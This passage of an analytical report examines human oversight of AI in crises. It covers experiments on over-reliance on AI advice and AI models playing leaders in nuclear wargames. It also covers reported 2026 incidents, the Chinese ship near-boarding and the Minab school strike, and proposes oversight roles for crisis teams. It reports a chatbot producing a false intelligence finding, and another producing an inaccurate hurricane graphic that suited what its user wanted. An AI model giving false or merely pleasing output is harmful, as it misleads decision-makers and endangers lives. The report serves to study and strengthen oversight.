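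They scored each person's AI background on an index that combined experience such as programming, familiarity such as reading about AI in the news, and two quiz questions. The chance that a person changed their answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the scale, 25% in the middle, and 16% at the top. The pattern was stronger for familiarity alone, with people in the middle most likely to change their answer (29%, compared with 19% at the bottom and 22% at the top).

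These rates include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how readily people followed advice rather than how much they over-relied on it. The overall figures also fit the theory less closely than the general pattern suggests, because people with the most AI background followed the AI less than people with none. Under the theory, novices should be the ones averse to AI.

The fall to 16% needs particular caution, because it depends on a fitted curve. Horowitz and Kahn modelled the log-odds of switching, which is the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. For a person with AI background *b*, and leaving other influences aside, this equals

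constant + 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

The curve peaks at *b* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. If switching is 20% at *b* = 0, the formula gives 16% only at *b* = 1. Nobody in the sample scored above 0.9, where the formula gives about 19%, and three quarters scored below about 0.31. The unadjusted rates also decline among people with more background, so switching likely falls somewhat, but probably by less than the drop from 25% to 16%.

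The cadets' average AI background score of 0.41 is almost exactly where willingness to follow the algorithm peaks. Based on that score alone, they should have been among the people most willing to follow it, yet they followed it less than the public did. The comparison is loose because the researchers changed the index slightly between the two studies, and the unadjusted rates peak earlier, at around 0.2. Still, it adds to the doubt that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

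Better evidence that knowing about AI helps comes from respondents who had done badly during practice. Horowitz and Kahn found that when these people changed their answers, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Knowing more about AI may therefore help people who are weak at the task decide when to take its advice.

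Skill at the task mattered in this larger sample as well. People who got every practice image wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers followed a supposedly well-tested AI about 20% of the time and an unfinished one 16%, while the weakest scorers followed both about equally often.

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do this job, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. The cadet study weakens that argument. If two groups of similar age and education can differ by a factor of two in how often they follow wrong advice, results from the public are a poor guide to how trained control room staff will behave. But cadets are students too, and identifying an aircraft silhouette is much simpler than responding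 to a failing dam.

### Professionals in simulated crises

Christopher Whyte, who studies emergency preparedness at Virginia Commonwealth University, has tested professionals on problems closer to a leader's work. In his simulations, participants decide how to respond to a developing crisis, and he varies AI's role in it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) ran such a simulation with national security decision-makers. The Wilder School, where he teaches, says they were almost 700 American and European professionals, but according to the article's abstract they came from across the United States. When participants saw AI tools shaping important events, they worried about overstepping and became reluctant to act assertively. They did not react this way without AI, or when it gave only limited help to human analysts.

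The strength of this reaction depended on how much training people had, and education generally made their choices more prudent. But a small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession altogether did not show this caution, and education made much less difference to their choices. According to the Wilder School, these participants accepted the risks and went ahead. Whyte calls this the "Great Machine" problem, after the discredited theory that great men drive history.

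Professionals' general belief that machines will replace them seems to have cancelled much of the benefit of their experience, which is worrying for anyone who relies on that experience as a safeguard. But Whyte could not assign people to hold this belief, and those who do may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as being more willing to take risks in any crisis.

It is also unclear how much of the result concerns oversight. The Wilder School describes participants responding to an "AI-based threat", and people facing a hostile system have a different job from people checking their own. Also, not every experiment on an opponent's AI finds an effect. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, ran crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers randomly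 varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, which had no observable effect on their strategy. The two findings could both be right, since knowing that a rival has AI is different from watching AI steer events. Even so, they make it hard to claim that AI in a crisis reliably makes experienced people cautious.

Whyte's *Bolts from the blue*, which appeared in the journal *International Relations*, separates the roles more clearly. He ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals and, as the Wilder School summarises them, compared three conditions:

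- **No AI.** Participants handled the crisis in the traditional way.
- **AI as decision support.** They behaved much as they did without it.
- **AI with authority to decide.** They hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence.

A good overseer asks for more intelligence when an output is doubtful, but if the system is right, the delay may lead to deaths. The simulation did not test participants on known errors, so it cannot show whether their hesitation would have helped them catch one.

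Most agencies have or want AI as decision support, and professionals using it this way behaved as if little had changed. That may be reassuring, since the tool did not paralyse them. But sharing the analysis with a machine did not by itself prompt the extra questions that people asked when the machine was in charge.

Whyte doubts that familiarity alone will solve the problem. A leader using a new system is unsure what it can do, who is in command, and who is morally responsible for the outcome, and these uncertainties add up. Practice with the software may settle the first, but it won't settle the other two, which depend on what the organisation has decided about authority and responsibility.

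The two earlier experiments in *Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) bear most directly on oversight. They studied how decision-makers judge AI inputs in a cyber conflict. Technical expertise helped them judge how useful and credible an input was, which supports the case for training. But when they believed a human had helped produce the input, expertise helped less, and they became willing to act on less information.

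This gives some experimental support to the fear that people in a long chain each assume someone else has checked. Suppose an analyst forwards a model's forecast of hospital admissions to a health director, who passes it to the governor. The note "reviewed by our analyst" may make both of them less careful, even if the analyst never checked the forecast itself. Having a human in the loop can therefore weaken oversight by people later in the chain, including those with the training to see the problem.

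### Dispatchers on real emergency calls

A trial in Copenhagen tested software that analysed live emergency calls and flagged those in which the patient's heart seemed to have stopped (Blomberg et al., 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*). A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives.

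Between September 2018 and the end of 2019, the software flagged 5,242 calls and showed the dispatcher an alert for a random half of them. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%). A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and the figures are compatible with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of about seven percentage points.

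This was disappointing because, across all calls, the software alone had detected 85% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working without alerts. The 90.5% covers only flagged calls, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures. Most of the arrests the software detected were ones dispatchers would have recognised anyway, so the alerts could do little to help.

The 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert look like under-reliance, because the machine was right and the dispatchers did not act on it. It is harder to say whether they were wrong to be sceptical. Only 654 of the 5,242 flagged calls, or one in eight, were confirmed arrests, so a dispatcher who ignored every alert would have been correct on about seven flagged calls in eight. Dispatchers who have learnt from experience that most alerts are false will naturally give the next one little weight.

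But a false alarm may lead only to a few extra questions or some unnecessary compressions, while a missed cardiac arrest can be fatal, so it can make sense to act on an alert that is probably wrong. Dispatchers don't learn this well from experience, because they meet false alarms far more often than arrests they would otherwise have missed. The totals also don't show why any particular alert failed to help. The dispatcher may have distrusted it, noticed it too late, or already settled on another explanation while talking to the caller.

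### When AI models play the leaders

Some crisis simulations put AI models in the leader's position. They give some idea of the advice a government might receive, but not of what its officials would do with it.

The first version of *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models that simulated the players' responses in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed broadly but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. *Artificial Instinct*, a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a simulated conflict in the Taiwan Strait in which the humans consistently tried to raise the stakes while the AI played defensively. The report also describes reliability problems with the AI's responses.

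The models in the 2024 experiment are now several generations old, and newer models may not share their tendencies. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis, and argues that nobody yet knows what causes AI to escalate.

A leader therefore cannot oversee such a system with a rule of thumb. At least one exercise found the AI more restrained than the people, so an adviser who discounted every AI recommendation to use force might sometimes make good advice worse.

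These games cannot test oversight because the people and the models played separately, so no player had to decide whether to accept an AI recommendation. The games offer at most some evidence of how often such a system is right, and even that is hard to establish because experts disagree about the right move in a nuclear crisis. Only experiments in which people oversee the system can show whether they would improve on its recommendations.

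### How much protection training gives

The best evidence for training concerns one error, accepting a wrong recommendation that the person can check. After adjustment, the cadets avoided following wrong advice about 92% of the time and the public about 82%. The benefit depends on how often the system is wrong. If it is wrong ten times in 100, that ten-point advantage prevents about one more error per 100 recommendations.

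Rejecting one more of the 90 correct recommendations would cancel that gain, and the cadet study could not have detected so small a change. Its margin of error for the difference in rejected correct advice is about five percentage points in either direction, and there is also doubt about what it counted. The training would still be worthwhile where following wrong recommendations does more harm than rejecting correct ones, but in Copenhagen the danger was dismissing a correct alert.

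The cadets also worked in unusually favourable conditions. Unlike most crisis leaders, they gave their own answer before seeing any advice, and they had a picture and a guide to check the advice against. Kahn and colleagues point out that individual judgement may not help much if standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

None of these studies measured whether trained people notice what an AI system leaves out. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not capture such errors because participants could revise an answer only if a recommendation had appeared. Knowing the shape of an aircraft's tail helps when the aircraft is on the screen, but to notice more omissions, a person would need to know what should be there. An experienced flood officer, for example, might wonder why nobody has called from the care home by the river.

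## What went wrong when real crisis decisions rested on AI output?

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that an analyst had produced with an AI chatbot. According to the report, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, but people familiar with the incident say this was false. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

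Real incidents include things that experiments leave out, such as long chains of people passing an output along. But the evidence about these incidents is poorer. Much of it comes from anonymous officials, and nobody knows how many similar decisions went well or how many errors never came to light.

### The Chinese ship

News outlets that retold CNN's story agree on most of the sequence:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
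2. The chatbot's answer drew on public information and secret signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.
3. The analyst used AI again to put this finding into the standard format of an intelligence report.
4. The analyst sent the report out, and it circulated across the military.
5. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
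6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered the mistake.

Four people told CNN about the incident anonymously, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to its questions. CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It also could not establish what the ship was carrying, according to Ynetnews's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. So the claim that the report was "entirely false" rests on one source's word.

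The retellings also disagree on points that matter for oversight. The Straits Times, in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while The Indian Express and Ynetnews attribute it to the chatbot. They all rely on the same CNN story, so the two that agree don't outweigh the one that differs. The retellings also differ on whether the analyst gave the secret intelligence to the chatbot or the system found it on its own. This matters because an analyst who had supplied the material could at least have checked the answer against it, while one who hadn't might never have seen the evidence behind the finding.

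On one reading, oversight failed each time someone received the finding. The analyst accepted it, those who received the report passed it on, and commanders sent up aircraft. The second use of AI probably made these failures more likely, because a report in the standard format, unlike a chatbot's answer, looks as if an analyst has already checked it. Whyte's experiments on cyber conflict are consistent with this, since expertise helped people less when they believed that a human had contributed to an AI input.

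A simple calculation shows why this matters. If each of *k* people has a probability *c* of noticing an error, and they check independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − *c*)^*k*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst and two other people each have an even chance of catching an error. If all three check the intelligence independently, the error gets through one time in eight. But if the second and third people only read the finished report and trust that the analyst checked the intelligence, it gets through about half the time. Adding more people therefore helps little unless they check the evidence themselves.

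On the other reading, oversight worked, because a person questioned the report and nobody boarded the ship. That is a fair point, since a system with several checks does not need all of them to succeed. How reassuring it is depends on why officials took another look. If the rules required them to re-examine the intelligence before every boarding, the same check would probably catch the next error, but if somebody just happened to have a doubt, the outcome was partly luck. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with finding the error, but Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that CNN's story does not explain how it was found.

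The check also came very late, when aircraft were already in the air. A delay of perhaps minutes or hours could have put armed Americans on a Chinese ship. The last check arguably succeeded after the earlier ones had failed.

AI may not deserve all the blame. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but nobody has reported what the analyst did to check the answer, and a careful analyst might have made the same mistake.

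The analyst's working conditions may have contributed. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure to produce reports faster. The government also has no single standard for verifying the output of these tools, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. One source said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. If so, the ship incident may have become known because it came so close to disaster.

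### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Bloomberg News investigated how the school became a target, and its account also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described its findings to the reporters anonymously.

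The best-supported finding is that American records were badly out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Just Security, an American journal of law and security policy, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labelled the building as part of the base in February 2026.

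An analyst had recorded changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The intelligence services therefore held the information needed to save the school for almost seven years, but kept it where the people choosing targets would not see it.

The school was then entered into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. Maven is software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps military staff plan and coordinate strikes. Early reports focused on Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, but Defense One (2026), an American defence news outlet, explained that Claude was only one part of the system. The school was eventually among the targets recommended for the first day.

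#### What part did AI play?

According to the officials in the inquiry, some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the records. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault.

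These two statements can both be true, because software can do exactly what the contract requires while its users believe it does more. A missing warning can mean that the software checked a record and found nothing wrong, or that it never checked. Staff who assumed it had checked would have relied on a safeguard that did not exist.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, makes the strongest opposing case. His sources, including former military officials, told him the compound was probably a "deliberate" target, one that planners had selected long before from intelligence and satellite images. People had failed to spot the changes in those images or add public information about the school to the database. Albergotti argues AI would probably have avoided this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

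Albergotti is probably right about where the error began. The wrong classification was years old, and a strike planned entirely by people from the same database could have hit the same building. But this doesn't settle whether the AI made people less likely to catch the error on the day of the strike. He wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg reported what staff had expected of Maven. Both accounts can be true if people created the error and then missed it partly because they trusted the software too much.

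Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* blames the attack on the Pentagon's over-reliance on AI, whereas the officials named it as one of several causes. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* is more careful, noting that no available reporting establishes that AI independently decided to attack a school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* considered it unclear whether AI played any role.

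Other causes had little to do with software. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time for finalising targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. Such reviews, which include mapping the civilians around a target, had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

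#### The inquiry and the changes to Maven

The Pentagon's inquiry began in March 2026, and officials have described it as nearly complete for several months. Senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried in October as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A United Nations fact-finding mission has published its conclusion that the US "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

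After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Staff had expected the software to do roughly this before the strike. The change is some indirect evidence that the function was missing or inadequate in February, although companies also add safeguards after an accident without admitting that their absence caused it.

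*TARGETING OVERHAUL*, in The Yeshiva World, summarises a further Bloomberg report of dozens of changes to the system. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets and added more public information to the process. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. Unless someone corrects the record after an error is flagged, the same error can return the next time staff draw up a list. A new flagging function may also encourage people to check less themselves, although they would now have somewhat better reason to do so.

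### Did each target get 86 seconds?

American officials told Bloomberg that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same figure. A thousand targets a day averages about one every 86 seconds.

It is tempting to conclude that a person had 86 seconds to check each target, but the figure measures how often targets were hit, not how long anyone spent on them. Many people can review targets at the same time, and they can start long before the first missile flies. The average review time depends on both:

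time per target = (number of review teams × hours available) ÷ number of targets

If reviewers had 48 hours before the attack to check 1,000 targets, and each team worked without a break on one target at a time, a single team would have had just under three minutes per target. Twenty teams would have had nearly an hour per target, and 100 teams almost five hours. I invented these team numbers because nobody has published the real one. The 48 hours are slightly less arbitrary, since Albergotti's sources describe people reviewing targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

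The pace also varied. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days, or one every 173 seconds on average, about twice the 86-second interval for the first day. These intervals don't measure how carefully people checked, since the longer one may only mean that fewer targets were left. O'Connor also describes the first day as a joint American and Israeli operation, so two militaries may have shared the reviewing.

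Even a correct average would be weak evidence about the school, because reviewers might spend hours on a bunker beneath a city and a few seconds on a compound that has been on the list for years. Older records are more likely to be out of date, yet familiar targets seem to need less checking.

Bloomberg's figure for preparing target lists is more informative. Maven cut much of that work from hours to several minutes. The work included assessing how proposed targets fitted the operation's aims, so the saving does not mean that somebody verified each building in minutes. However, staff who spend less time with a list have fewer chances to notice something odd, even if looking for errors is not their task.

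Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, insisted in March that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. That may well be true of the strike on the school, in which case a person approved a target whose description was wrong.

### When approval takes seconds

Israel's Lavender system uses AI to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas. As Keating recounts, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that early in the Gaza war, military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its output, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One of the magazine's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

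The Israeli army disputes this. It has described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that it is a list of people approved for attack, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (Vision of Humanity) similarly describes analysts assessing the output and a more senior intelligence officer confirming the strike.

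Both accounts could be accurate, because one describes the procedure and the other describes what people did. Two approvals take very little time if each person only confirms that the previous step happened. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one. The rejection rate would be particularly useful, because if the system was wrong about 10% of the time and reviewers rejected almost nothing, they must have missed most of the errors.

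If the claims are correct, a 20-second check that only establishes a person's sex would miss nearly all of the mistakes that matter, because a man misidentified as a Hamas member would still pass it. The problem is therefore what the reviewer checked as well as how long it took, and checking the same thing for a full minute would have helped very little.

People were giving brief approval to machine output before modern AI. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

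A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the software's criteria for recognising such a missile were too broad, and that training had not prepared crews to identify false alarms. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed too, so the crew lacked the evidence that could most quickly have shown that the software was wrong. Unlike someone approving a planned target, they also had a strong reason not to wait, because a real missile could have killed them.

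### The hurricane graphic

In a less dramatic case in October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias had made landfall on the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic he had made with an AI chatbot. It showed where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might threaten the coast, but it was inaccurate. A meteorologist noticed and called Laura Myers, who directs the Center for Advanced Public Safety at the University of Alabama. Myers described the incident to Grist, an environmental news magazine.

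The account is second-hand, and it does not establish exactly what was wrong with the graphic, whether anyone acted on it, or whether the county corrected it. Myers explained that the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county and that the chatbot did what he wanted. His motive was reasonable, but a graphic that gets people's attention can look successful to the person who requested it even if it shows the wind in the wrong place.

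Nothing in her account suggests that anyone else saw the graphic before the public did. The same person apparently requested, judged and published it. This avoided hand-over errors but left no colleague to notice the mistake, and the meteorologist's knowledge was used only after publication.

Unauthorized use of generative AI may be common in emergency management. Most agencies do not permit staff to use it, but experts interviewed by Grist believe that many do anyway, some through personal accounts. A ban that people ignore can make oversight worse, because a manager who hides their use of a chatbot cannot easily ask a colleague to check its output.

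Experience also affects how well a person can check AI output. Rob Dale, a former meteorologist who runs emergency management in a Michigan county, said he would let a chatbot draft an alert but would keep control over sending it. He could probably recognise a bad forecast. As Grist notes, an inexperienced manager in a hurry would not know how to evaluate the output, even with control of the "send" button.

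AI can expose the gaps in a weak message instead of making it look finished. Grist also describes a test in which a model from the company EM1 rewrote a county's flood alert. The original omitted the location of the flood and the area that people had to leave. The model wrote a clearer alert and left marked blanks for both, so an officer would know what to find out before sending it. No one has reported that the standard format in the Chinese ship incident gave readers a similar prompt.

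### Where each chain broke

An error can enter at the source, seem more credible because of how it is presented, go unnoticed in a hand-over, or get through final approval. The table shows where each case fits in this sequence. The entries for the ship and Lavender are based on what unnamed sources told reporters.

| | Source | Form | Hand-over | Final approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese ship** | The AI-assisted analysis misidentified the cargo | AI put the finding into a standard report | The report circulated with the error in it | Officials stopped the operation just before boarding |
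| **Minab school** | The database listed a military site | The site appeared among other recommended targets | The 2019 note never reached the database, and staff expected Maven to flag stale records | The strike went ahead |
| **Lavender** | The system was wrong up to 10% of the time | It marked people as suspected Hamas members | Unknown | Personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp", which the army disputes |
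| **Patriot, 2003 (the Tornado)** | The software misclassified an aircraft | The display showed an incoming missile | None that mattered | The crew fired |
| **Hurricane graphic** | The chatbot produced an inaccurate picture | It appeared as a county graphic | None known | The manager published it |

In every case, the error was present before the final decision, and a person still had the power to stop it. The common promise that a human will make the final decision would therefore have changed nothing. Final approval is still useful, since it stopped the boarding, but approvers can correct an error at its source only if they can examine what lies behind the version they receive.

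The errors also differed in how long before the decision they occurred. The Patriot crew had to catch a mistake made seconds earlier, so only training, better software or a second signal could have helped. The mistake about the school was years old, and anyone who had connected the 2019 note to the database could have corrected it in peacetime, without persuading a commander to delay an attack.

People are known to have caught the error in only two of the cases, the ship and the graphic. In both, they had something to compare with the AI output. The officials went back to the intelligence behind the report, and the meteorologist already knew how such winds behave. These two cases are thinly documented and can't establish a general pattern, but they fit the experiments with the cadets, who resisted wrong advice when they had a picture and a guide to check it against.

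## Which human roles need to be defined before a crisis?

A common promise about AI in war and disaster is that a human makes the final decision. To make that a defined role, an organisation has to decide who the person is, what they must look at, how long they have, and whether they may refuse. Before the strike on the school in Minab, some staff relied on the software to catch outdated records, but its maker says it was never meant to do that, so possibly nobody was responsible for checking them.

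The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but appointing an overseer is only a start. A duty officer appointed to that role has little time to check a flood forecast if they first see it one minute before the mayor signs an order based on it.

### A framework for dividing up the work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme for assigning oversight work, developed from the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar on human oversight. It keeps the usual definition of oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risks to a sufficient degree, but adds that oversight is deliberate and that people intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

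An organisation planning for a crisis has to deliberately designate its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, because being in the room does not make someone an overseer.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to be effective. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person also finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone. Only synergy accounts for the harm overseers do when they reject good advice. A flood agency that aimed only for error detection could accept an officer who caught every false warning but also delayed most of the true ones.

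The framework separates the task layer from the oversight layer. In a flood control room, the task layer consists of the forecasting job, the model, the officers who use it and the procedures they follow. The oversight layer has its own task, people and procedures, and sometimes its own technology, such as an alarm for a failing river gauge. One person can have a role in both layers. For example, a radiologist who reads scans with an AI system also oversees it when she corrects its report.

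Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further by what it acts on:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. An officer rejects tonight's forecast because one gauge is sending nonsense.
- **Systemic oversight** looks at many outputs and changes the system or the way people use it. An engineer notices that the model predicted the last three flood peaks too late, and has it retrained.
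- **Compliance oversight** enforces rules and contracts. An official suspends the model because the supplier never delivered the promised tests.

The outdated record of the school in Minab was mainly a systemic problem. A reviewer with a few minutes on the eve of the attack was in a poor position to find it, while someone whose job was to reconcile the databases had almost seven years to do so.

People at every level follow the same loop: they monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the result. Monitoring can fail because information is missing, as when a gauge is offline, because nobody is watching the screen that shows it, or because someone misreads it. For example, someone may take a falling river level as good news when the water is already pouring through a gap upstream. To intervene, a person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that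 is still possible in the time left.

Working in teams, Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues did not test whether organisations that complete the template catch more errors.

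### Six roles in a crisis team

The framework does not list roles for disasters. Applying it to a crisis team could produce the six roles below, which are illustrative and untested.

| Role | Information | Time | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision owner** | The output, what the checker confirmed, and open objections | A protected slot before the deadline | Weighing one harm against another | To give or refuse the order |
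| **Tool operator** | The system's inputs, their age, and known faults | The whole shift | Running the tool and explaining its limits | To report a fault straight to the decision owner |
| **Source checker** | The evidence behind the output, and a source the system did not use | A fixed number of minutes with no other task | Knowledge of rivers, disease or whatever the threat is | To contact people in the field and call a claim unconfirmed |
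| **Holder of the authority to stop** | Warning signs that the team agreed in advance | Able to step in at any moment | Recognising when the tool is outside its limits | To take the output out of use without asking permission |
| **Keeper of the decision log** | What the screen showed, who said what, and when | From the first alert to the end | Fast, accurate notes | To ask for a missing name or reason |
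| **System approver** | Test results and the conditions in which the tool fails | Weeks beforehand, and again after each incident | Judging whether the tests fit local conditions | To restrict or withdraw the tool |

The authority to stop needs the most careful wording, because its effect depends on the decision. Stopping a missile strike prevents an irreversible act, but stopping a flood evacuation leaves people in danger. It therefore makes sense to let the person with this authority withdraw the AI's output, but not veto the action. The team then falls back on patrol reports and the manual flood plan, since a withdrawn forecast is no evidence that the levee is safe.

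A small county may have only three people on duty, but one person can fill more than one role. The operator can probably keep the log, especially if the software records its own outputs. Having the same person operate the software and check its output is riskier, as the inaccurate hurricane graphic in Alabama showed.

Emergency services in the United States already have a structure that could include most of these roles. Under the Incident Command System, an incident commander directs sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. The planning section collects information and keeps the records, so the operator, the checker and the log keeper would fit there. The safety officer can already halt unsafe work, so they would be a natural choice to hold the authority to stop use of the AI model. However, a safety officer trained to spot physical hazards may not recognise when the model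 is failing, so the operator must be able to alert them directly.

The incident commander makes many tactical decisions, but the power to order an evacuation often lies with a mayor or governor. That person may be on a plane when the alert comes, so the plan has to name a deputy with the same legal power. The system approver is outside the command structure, because approval has to come before an incident and the command structure forms only after one begins.

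Air traffic control is the closest comparison among the template's four cases. Controllers oversee the AI's predictions for their own sector, while supervisors watch the whole airspace and can split a sector that has become too busy. Both may override a recommendation or switch off a faulty function, and engineers study the logs afterwards. The completed template still lists unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as a risk. Since this risk exists even in a heavily regulated workplace, a flood team that last met a year ago should not assume that everyone knows who switches off the model.

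### Thirty minutes at a levee

An invented example shows how the roles work under pressure. A system predicts that a levee will breach in 90 minutes. Evacuating the district behind it takes 60 minutes, so the order must go out within 30.

| Minutes | Who acts | What they do | If they haven't finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0–10** | Source checker and operator | The checker calls the levee patrol and reads a gauge that the model does not use. The operator reports how old the data are | The checker lists what is confirmed and what isn't, and the team moves on |
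| **10–15** | The whole team, led by the holder of the authority to stop | Each person gives the best reason to think the forecast is wrong | Unresolved objections go to the decision owner as unresolved |
| **15–20** | Decision owner (the mayor) | Orders the evacuation or refuses it. The log keeper writes down the reason | The mayor may use the reserve for one named question |
| **20–30** | Whoever the mayor is waiting for | Answers that question | At minute 30 the incident commander orders the evacuation, under powers the mayor delegated beforehand |

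The reserve also protects against an early breach. If the mayor gives the order at minute 20, the district is empty at minute 80, ten minutes before the predicted breach. Each minute of the reserve that the team uses for more checking reduces this margin by a minute. Logistics staff can send buses towards the district at minute 0, since buses are easy to call back.

The team should evacuate when the check is unfinished because of the relative size of the two possible mistakes. Let *C* be the harm an evacuation does, *L* the harm if the levee breaks with people still behind it, and *p* the probability of a breach. On the simplifying assumption that an evacuation saves everyone and costs the same whether or not the levee holds, ordering one is better if

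*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If a breach would be 20 times as harmful as an evacuation, the threshold for evacuating is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If the checker's first calls reduce the probability of a breach from 60% to 30%, the decision is still to evacuate. The ten minutes of checking are useful only if they might bring the probability below 5%, so the checker should start with something that could do that, such as finding out whether a broken gauge produced the whole forecast.

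The rule would be reversed for the Chinese ship. If the navy can board the ship tomorrow, waiting does little harm, but a mistaken boarding could do a great deal, so the operation should wait until the check is finished. That case suits a hold point, a step that nobody may pass until someone has made a named check. At the levee, people could drown if a hold point had no time limit. Someone has to choose the default for each kind of decision before the crisis, because five minutes is too short to argue over *C* and *L*.

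The team may also have less time than the table shows. If the forecast rests on readings that were already 12 minutes old when the alert appeared, the time available is 90 − 60 − 12 = 18 minutes, which is too short for the planned 20 minutes of checking, dissent and decision. So the operator should state the age of the data first, and the team needs a shorter routine for such cases. Similarly, if an update at minute 8 moves the breach forward to minute 75, the last moment for the order is minute 15, and the mayor has to decide almost at once. Only an exercise would show whether a real team could keep to such a schedule.

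### Do defined roles reduce errors?

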